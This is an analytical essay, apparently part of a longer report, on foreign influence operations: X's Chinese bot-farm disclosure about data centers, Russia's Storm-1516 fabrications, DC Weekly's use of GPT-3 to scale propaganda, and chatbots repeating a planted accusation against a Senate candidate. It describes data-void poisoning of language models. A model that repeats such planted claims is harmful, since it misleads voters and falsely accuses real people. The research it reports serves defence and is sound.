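On August 27, X announced that it had identified a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about AI and energy. X released a short description and several screenshots. It did not name the accounts or their operators, explain the link to China, or say how many people had seen the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. TechSpot guesses that they criticized tariffs, as in OpenAI's report, but there is no evidence either way.

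Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) notes that Musk's fortune relies on data centers for his AI businesses, and that X did not respond to a request for comment. His rocket company, SpaceX, also has plans for data centers in orbit, according to *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026), a digest from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). X says it wants to protect authentic debate, and its statement called the argument over data centers "legitimate".

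X and OpenAI may have described the same operation. TechSpot found that at least two of X's sample images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report. OpenAI had accused the operators of trying to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI", and X also used those seven words, after "could". X may have drawn on OpenAI's report, or the two companies may have shared information. Anyone who took X's August announcement as independent confirmation of the June report may have counted one campaign twice.

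Darren Linvill runs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University with Patrick Warren. The Hub has a tool that keeps data from accounts X has suspended, and Linvill searched it for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots and listed by OpenAI in June. According to Stan, the search returned 90 posts, all from January, and Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had suspended them after two or three posts each, probably before they could gain followers. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and told Business Insider that no real humans had seen the posts.

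That conclusion goes a little further than his evidence, because 59 accounts are fewer than a third of the 200 and a search for one hashtag misses any account that didn't use it. But X presumably chose screenshots that showed the problem at its worst, and the screenshots led him to posts that nobody had read.

X did well on detection, apparently in January. It hasn't explained why it announced the result seven months later, in the middle of an election campaign. The announcement had 3.2 million views by September 1, so X showed the Chinese cartoons to far more Americans than the operators had.

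A case from earlier in the year was easier for outsiders to judge because the evidence didn't come only from X. ASPI describes how Clemson's researchers identified 130 accounts that posed as ordinary people in Australia, the United States and the Philippines. X then suspended the network, which it had not found itself.

### From fake accounts to real neighbors

Many commentators ignored the difference between 200 accounts and a national movement. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire article *X Smashes Massive Chinese Bot Army Targeting American Energy, AI Supremacy* that the bots had pushed "viral claims", although X had said nothing about their reach. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* collected other reactions. Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, wrote that "the negative sentiment started with China". Jared Moskowitz, a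 Democratic congressman from Florida, said that foreign psychological operations were dividing Americans and that "it has been working". Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, had similarly called OpenAI's report a "blockbuster" and China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate, although OpenAI had found that the operation reached almost no audience.

Opinion polls don't fit the claim that China started the opposition. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, reported by Axios, 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points from February and March. The increase came after X had suspended the accounts Linvill found. The opposition also crosses party lines. Jim Prosser, a former head of corporate communications at Twitter, told Axios that a position shared by the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic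 governor of New York is probably not the result of a Chinese psychological operation.

The accusation has been most harmful to identifiable people. In May, Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, was promoting Stratos, a data center planned on 40,000 acres in Box Elder County, Utah, that hundreds of residents had protested. O'Leary said on Fox News that his staff had studied IP addresses and discovered "two cells inside of Utah". WNYC reports that he accused a nonprofit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, of working for the Chinese government, and named current and former employees of both.

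An IP address may suggest a person's location, but it doesn't show who is paying them. Elizabeth Hutchings of the Alliance said O'Leary had claimed that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR found in the group's tax records that its 2024 revenue was about $200,000, in line with the previous ten years. Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and that he now faces a defamation suit. He also agreed to cut the project to a quarter of its size. Deseret News' *Chinese Social Media Bots Push Anti-Data Center Talking Points* (2026) cites a poll in which 60 percent of Utah voters opposed the data center and 26 percent supported it.

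O'Leary made his accusations before either company published anything, but the disclosures gave people with similar suspicions something to cite, and some of those people can open investigations. In June, House Republicans asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against data centers. According to Axios, their letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, a figure that includes local campaigns regardless of who encouraged them. *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Senator Tom Cotton also asked the Justice Department to investigate. If agents look for Chinese money by going through the records of residents' groups, the harm to civil liberties will fall mainly on people who have only attended a county meeting.

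One of X's screenshots showed a bot sharing an article from the Southern Maryland Chronicle. The Chronicle's owner, David Higgins II, told the Free Beacon that he had no relationship with the accounts and had not asked for or paid for the promotion.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a pro-cryptocurrency group that alleged foreign involvement in May, makes a more careful version of the industry's argument. It accepts that Americans have legitimate concerns about water, energy costs and the grid, but argues that voters should know who funds the campaigns that shape local decisions. This request is reasonable if it also applies to the companies that fund campaigns in favor of data centers. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, acknowledges that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds American fringe groups, and that in one or two places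 such groups helped many angry residents block a project. Money from a known donor is a matter for disclosure law, and it isn't an influence operation unless somebody hides its source.

The threat intelligence company Alethea documented Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media coverage of the dispute, and the New York Times reported its findings in July. Richards found that nearly all of Alethea's examples were reposts or rewrites of American journalism, such as thermal images of data centers that PBS had broadcast. Alethea told him that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", but in the same analysis it warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition". Readers who hear that Russia promotes a PBS film may start to distrust the film, even though its content is the same.

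### What outside access would have settled

Twitter used to give researchers the posts of networks it removed. The last such release DiResta describes came the day before Musk bought the company. In August X published only its conclusion, so nobody outside could judge whether its evidence led to the Chinese government or only to an address in China. Giving researchers the posts, as Twitter once did, would have answered most of the open questions.

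| Open question | What X could have released |
|---|---|
| Did X and OpenAI find the same operation? | Account names, to compare with those in OpenAI's report |
| Did any real people respond? | Views, replies and followers for all 200 accounts |
| When did X catch the accounts? | Dates of creation and suspension |
| What was the rest of the farm for? | Posts from a random sample of the other accounts |
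| Did the farm also post in favor of data centers? | All of the farm's posts on the subject |
| Who ran it? | Login and device records, shown in confidence to vetted researchers |

A random sample of 1,000 accounts would show how common each of the farm's main subjects was to within about three percentage points. It would probably include only one account that posted about data centers, which suggests the subject mattered little to the operators.

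Researchers can do some of this work without X's help. In the interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Warren says his team can measure a planted story's share of the conversation on X from counts of posts that contain particular words, without collecting the posts. The method works when a story uses unusual words, such as #capacityauction. It would fail for a post complaining that the electricity bill has gone up again, because thousands of Americans write the same thing and only X's records can separate the operators' complaints from theirs.

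Even a full release from X would not rule out secret Chinese payments to American influencers. Evidence of those would have to come from bank records or from the influencers. Linvill told NPR that he can't rule out such payments, although he saw no need for them when so many people already opposed data centers. A release would also need safeguards, because X may have put a sincere American on its list by mistake. X could scramble the names of small accounts in the public version, as Twitter did, and let researchers check the originals before anyone accuses a real American critic of being a Chinese bot.

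## Storm-1516 under all three frameworks

The Chinese cartoons about power auctions reached almost nobody, but Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that invents scandals about politicians, has reached millions of people. Two members of Congress repeated one of its stories. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 190 fabrications since August 2023. More than 40 percent target Ukraine, and about a third concern elections in other countries. Researchers exposed the campaign in December 2023, so governments, platforms and educators have had three years to respond.

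### Two yachts

Storm-1516 works by narrative laundering. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) describes three stages, named after those of money laundering. In placement, operators put an invented story online. In layering, they pass it through sources that look more and more legitimate. In integration, real people begin sharing it on their own.

In November 2023 one story claimed that associates of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought two yachts for $75 million with stolen military aid. It first appeared on an obscure YouTube channel. According to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*, the campaign usually starts a story by having a supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist post a video on a new channel. The operators often hire these people. Facta's *Storm-1516, the pro-Russian disinformation operation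 threatening the public debate* (2025) reports an estimate by the French agency VIGINUM that more than half of the operations used recruited voices or actors. In another story, a woman posing as an employee of Cartier in New York said that Zelenskyy's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent more than $1 million there. The woman lived in Russia and had never worked for Cartier.

The yacht story then moved to DC Weekly, a fake American news site with invented journalists. People who wanted to share the story could now link to an article instead of a stranger's video. Influencers also do much of the layering, sometimes for very little money. The person behind one X account admitted taking $100 to post a fake video of Haitians voting illegally in the United States.

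Integration followed quickly, as tens of thousands of people repeated the yacht story on social media. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to it on X and called aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war". JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, repeated the claim while explaining why he opposed more aid. The brokers selling the yachts denied it. Repetition by politicians this prominent is Category Five on the Breakout Scale. But Vance had opposed aid to Ukraine before the story existed, so it probably gave him an argument without changing his position.

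The Soviet Union used the same method. In 1983 the KGB planted a story in an Indian newspaper claiming that American scientists had created AIDS, and it took years to spread worldwide. Linvill and Warren (2023) conclude in *Infektion's Evolution* that the current campaign distributes its stories faster, in greater volume and at lower cost.

### How DC Weekly used AI

DC Weekly needed a steady supply of ordinary news so that an occasional planted story would not stand out. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. On September 20 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is known because some published articles contained notes from the model. One included the statement that the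 article "adopts a cynical tone when discussing the US government". Other notes contained scores for how important a story was, which suggests that the model also helped choose what to publish.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) used the site's switch to AI as a natural experiment, comparing articles from before and after it in a set of 22,889 from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before AI. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the gain.

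Wack and colleagues also report a wider range of topics. Their measure, entropy, is zero when an article covers one topic and rises as it mixes in more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 percent, though they call it almost double. Because it averages scores for individual articles, it is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects. A separate analysis showed much more content about guns and crime, even after allowing for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

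In the last part of the study, 880 Americans read articles about the invasion of Ukraine published before or after the switch. Both the older and newer articles made readers agree more with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more without losing quality. The participants were paid to read the articles, so the study can't show how many people read the site. The operators may also have changed other things in September.

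Leaked notes were useful evidence for defenders. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) also uses leaked instructions to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced its text. But only careless operators leave them, and better models make such mistakes less often. Exposure also did the operators little harm. After the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub identified DC Weekly in December 2023, similar sites named after other American cities soon appeared. VIGINUM later estimated that the network, called CopyCop, had more than 290 sites. Its administrator is John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff whom the EU sanctioned in December 2025.

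### Who blamed Russia, and what followed

Microsoft's threat analysts named the campaign Storm-1516 in 2024. The company gives "Storm" numbers to groups it hasn't fully identified, so it was not attributing the campaign to a particular agency with this name.

VIGINUM published a much fuller account in May 2025, after studying 77 operations. VIGINUM (2025) confirmed that people close to the Russian government were involved, including Dougan and members of two networks, one built by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner, and the other by the nationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin. The Washington Post obtained a European intelligence service's files, which identify Yury Khoroshenky of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, as the campaign's paymaster and coordinator. VIGINUM called him a "potential officer" of GRU Unit 29155 and said it could not confirm that he or the unit had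 a direct role.

The French Foreign Ministry was less careful than VIGINUM. Its statement *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), released the same day as VIGINUM's report, calls Storm-1516 a group "created by Russia", but also says the group is only "reportedly" linked to people close to the government. Readers who saw only the ministry's statement would have thought the evidence stronger than it was.

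Germany went further on December 12, 2025, when it summoned the Russian ambassador. Its officials said they could "state definitively" that Russia had used Storm-1516 during the February election, according to Euronews (2025). The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reports that a government spokesman blamed the GRU and cited an analysis by Germany's intelligence services. Outsiders can check the fake websites and deepfakes he described, but not the evidence that connects them to the GRU. VIGINUM's account had also become more definite by then, and *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* reports that the agency considers the GRU to be running the campaign.

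The EU sanctioned Dougan three days later. That month Russia awarded him a medal for his part in the "information war", according to The Ukrainian Week. Britain sanctioned three senior GRU figures in July 2026 for directing cyber and hybrid operations (The Straits Times' *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026)). In November the EU sanctioned 30 more people for actions on Russia's behalf (Council of the EU's *Russia's FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026)).

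None of this visibly slowed the campaign. Meduza reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Storm-1516 produced fakes at twice the rate of a year earlier and aimed several dozen at Hungary's election. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 campaigns against Armenia. Elections in both countries may explain much of the increase, and nobody knows how active the campaign would have been without sanctions. Still, most of the people responsible live in Russia, where a ban on travel to France is a tolerable penalty.

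The security framework did well on detection, since researchers exposed the operation about four months after its first known story. The harm to civil liberties was modest because investigators concentrated on hidden websites and payments rather than on everyone who repeated a story. If a security service had opened files on Greene and Vance for repeating a fabricated Russian story, it would have been investigating lawmakers for what they said in a debate about aid.

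### What platforms took down

The usual detectors for fake networks look for many accounts acting together. They have little to detect in Storm-1516, where VIGINUM saw no widespread use of bots. The operators place a story through one or two throwaway accounts, then pay people with real followers to spread it.

Throwaway accounts can also look harmless until operators use them. To spread a false story that Zelenskyy and the financier George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine, the operators invented a French freelance journalist named Jules Vincent. His X account dated from 2018 and began posting about the environment on November 15, 2023. It shared the fake video twelve days later and had gone quiet by early December. A moderator who examined the account before the video appeared would have found posts about pollution in imperfect French.

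The influencers are easier to find because they keep their accounts. One X account, Johnny Midnight, published almost 60 of the stories Bloomberg counted, or roughly three in ten, and has more than 630,000 followers. Nobody has publicly identified its owner. Since February 2024 it has had a paid blue check mark, which makes its posts more visible. The European Commission later fined X partly because people could mistake that mark for proof of identity. When Bloomberg asked X about the account, X banned it, then restored it a week later without comment. Users who saw the fakes can't tell whether the owner won a fair appeal or X decided it didn't object to the posts.

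*Fake News Flooding Europe*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, gives an audience figure for one of the 2024 fakes about Kamala Harris, then the Democratic presidential candidate, and her running mate, Tim Walz. Other figures come from the French account and the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Fake | Audience before anyone acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 2024 videos about Harris and Walz | 4.3 million views | Removed |
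| Story linking French president Emmanuel Macron to Jeffrey Epstein, on an imitation news site | Over 1 million views | The site closed the same day |
| Video accusing Texas Senate candidate James Talarico, October 2026 | Over 850,000 views | X suspended the account that posted it within a day |

Even a same-day response came after a large audience had seen the fake. For the Macron story, the operators had stolen a real reporter's name and photograph and put 91 fake articles online under his name before the accusation appeared. A search for his name might have exposed the site in time.

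France told the platforms about Storm-1516 in May 2025 and reminded them of their duties under the Digital Services Act. Fifteen months later, accounts that researchers had already tied to the operation were still starting or joining new stories. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) found four such accounts using cloned websites and logos of respected media to undermine confidence in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Facta reports that platforms had suspended few of the throwaway accounts journalists exposed.

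Platforms could have acted on these accounts without judging anyone's opinions, because undisclosed payment and impersonation are deceptive regardless of a post's content. But payment is hard to prove, since platforms don't see a $100 transfer made elsewhere and many people share such stories unpaid because they like them. An account that has posted dozens of fakes from the same source deserves investigation, but the platform should tell the owner the reason for any ban, and X should explain publicly why it reverses one.

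### Eleven stories on X

To measure the campaign's effect on public conversation, Warren, Linvill and Saucier, all at Clemson, chose 11 false stories from July 2023 to December 2024. Each claimed that the Zelenskyys had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht or a French vineyard. Many of the stories contained a word that people almost never used in connection with the president. For example, people had little reason to mention Zelenskyy and "Bugatti" together until Storm-1516 published a forged invoice for a $4.5 million car in July 2024.

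For each week from four weeks before a story appeared to four weeks after its first week, Warren and colleagues used counts from a commercial monitoring service to calculate the share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy that also mentioned the story's keywords. They did the same with Google search scores. To check that people weren't merely replacing one accusation with another, they also had an OpenAI model classify 40,000 random posts by whether they implied that Zelenskyy was corrupt.

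They then compared each story's later weeks with its previous four weeks, so that differences between stories would not distort the result. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Share of posts or searches about Zelenskyy | Before the story | Week it appeared | One week later | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts with the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | +7.6 | +0.9 | +1.6, not significant |
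| X posts implying corruption | 10.2% | +6.8 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Google searches with the keywords | 0.1% | +5.3 | +2.5 | +0.8 |

About 75,000 posts a day on X mentioned the couple, so 7.6 percent comes to about 40,000 posts in an average week. Linvill rounds the figure to 8 percent in the interview with Jackson and Hendrix and says that any marketing company would celebrate it. Bots probably don't account for the result, because it was similar or larger when the researchers removed the accounts with the fewest followers, and people were also searching Google for the keywords.

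The keyword count includes posts that mock or correct a story, but the corruption measure separates those out and rose by nearly as much. In a comparison with human readers on 299 posts, however, the model behind that measure missed about four in ten of the posts implying corruption, although it was usually right when it flagged one. Events could also have contributed to the rise. For example, if the operators released stories while Congress was arguing about aid, some of the extra talk of corruption would have come from that argument. This is less of a problem for the keyword result, since a debate about aid wouldn't lead people to mention "Cartier".

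The selection probably makes the campaign look more effective than it was, because researchers are less likely to have noticed a fake that nobody shared. Warren and colleagues suggest that if the campaign's other stories did as well, it influenced 7 to 10 percent of the discussion of its chosen subjects throughout the 18 months. That seems too high for any one subject. Only 21 of the 65 known stories from the period targeted the Zelenskyys, so even if all 21 had done equally well, they would have averaged about 2 percent of the conversation about the couple over those 78 weeks.

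The study shows that a foreign operator can repeatedly put a subject into public conversation, but not that anyone believed the stories. Forty thousand posts may come from far fewer people, many of whom already disliked Zelenskyy, and someone who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking whether the story is false. Support for Ukraine fell among Republican-leaning Americans in these years but not among Democrats, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that Storm-1516 caused the decline.

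One study argues that the Storm-1516 campaign can succeed without changing minds. Politicians follow what their supporters are talking about, so a senator who sees thousands of posts about Ukrainian yachts may conclude that voters care about corruption more than they do. This is plausible, and research on legislators' Twitter use supports part of it, but the study didn't measure any politician's decision. The study's strongest contribution is correcting a misreading of earlier work. Studies that found no effect of Russian posts in 2016 compared people who saw them with people who didn't, so they missed any effect on people who heard the same story later from a friend or a congresswoman.

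### Warnings and corrections

Public health officials would want to know how many people a false story reached. View counts, the usual measure, are a poor guide. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) reports that 30 false claims about France and Germany reached "hundreds of millions of viewers". The two countries together have about 150 million inhabitants, so the figure must largely count repeated views or people elsewhere. The Clemson method is better because it compares discussion of a subject before and after a known exposure, although it can't identify who was exposed.

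The pattern it found resembles an outbreak that can't sustain itself. A story's share of the conversation fell by almost nine-tenths within a week, which implies that each new sharer recruited fewer than one other. Storm-1516 kept the subject in circulation by publishing new stories, and over the whole period its 11 stories raised the share of posts implying corruption by about one percentage point. In an epidemic model, these new stories would be cases arriving from outside. Cutting off the accounts that start the stories would then matter more than making the last few readers immune.

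Fact-checkers examined nearly all 11 stories, often quickly, but posts implying corruption outnumbered posts correcting such claims by more than 27 to one. That ratio makes correction look weaker than it was, because the larger number includes every complaint about Ukrainian corruption, some of them accurate. The ratio also leaves out people who read a fact-check in a newspaper and didn't post about it.

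Advance warnings have been less common. VIGINUM produced a booklet that introduces its Storm-1516 report to adults and young people, with exercises such as searching for the origin of an image. Google's prebunking videos for the 2024 European elections taught viewers general techniques, which wouldn't help them much with a forged invoice. The trials covered earlier did not test a warning about paid actors posing as witnesses.

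Storm-1516 is unusually suitable for such a warning because it repeats itself, accusing Walz of sexual abuse in 2024 and the German Green candidate Robert Habeck in 2025. Election officials could have told voters in 2026 to expect an unknown accuser in a video from an unknown account. But people might then dismiss real victims, who may also be unknown and afraid to show their faces. A more careful warning would describe the forgery without casting doubt on the accusation, and ask viewers to check whether any journalist had spoken to the person in the video.

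### A fake video in Texas

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexual abuse. It was one of several fakes released before the midterms. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that the campaign's targets included three Democratic Senate candidates. Graphika and other independent researchers linked the Talarico video to Storm-1516. In 2024, US agencies had blamed Russia for the fake Bucks County ballot video within a day, but the government had since closed most of the offices that did such work.

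Within a day, X suspended the account that posted the video, but the claim had already spread beyond X. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a test that NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims, ran the morning after the video appeared. When NewsGuard asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of such abuse, the chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the invented accusation. Google's AI Overview, which appears above its search results, also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention it.

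The Clemson search data shows that people who meet a startling claim look it up, mostly in the first week. A chatbot answers them in the hours before reporters have published anything, a gap known as a data void. The chatbot then does the layering that DC Weekly once did, without the operators having to pay for it or even intend it. It isn't clear that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots.

Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, on subjects with little mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers on contested subjects and repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of them. The questions targeted data voids, so the result doesn't describe ordinary use. The group proposes a regularly updated list of state-run sites for models to exclude.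 Such a list would have done little in the first hours of the Talarico story, which began with a new video. It would also give its maintainers considerable power over what millions of people read. Conservative outlets have sued over official support for this group's ratings.

None of the three frameworks was designed for a chatbot that repeats a planted claim. Security analysts can identify the operator and pass on the indicators, but that information has to reach the product in time. Microsoft's analysts named Storm-1516 in 2024, and in 2026 Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, repeated one of its stories. Content moderation deals with users who deceive others, but Copilot wasn't a fake account, and suspending the account on X didn't change Copilot's answer. The EU's election guidelines cover generative AI and advise companies to base answers about elections on official sources, but they don't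 protect voters in Texas.

The public health framework fits best, since the failure was that a false story filled the gap left by an unanswered question. That framework's remedy would be for the chatbot to say that the accusation comes from an anonymous video and that no news organization has confirmed it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September, and Microsoft had warned that election information can be incomplete and change quickly. Neither company replied to NewsGuard's questions.

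Outsiders can't find out how many Texans received the false answer. Google and Microsoft probably can, because their systems may still hold the questions and replies. They could publish the number and show a correction to the people who asked, as Twitter did in 2018 for users who had engaged with Russian accounts. This would mean searching records of what voters asked about a candidate, so the companies should automate the search and keep no list of names. Having the chatbots refuse to discuss new accusations would be simpler, but it would also hide true ones in the last days before a vote.
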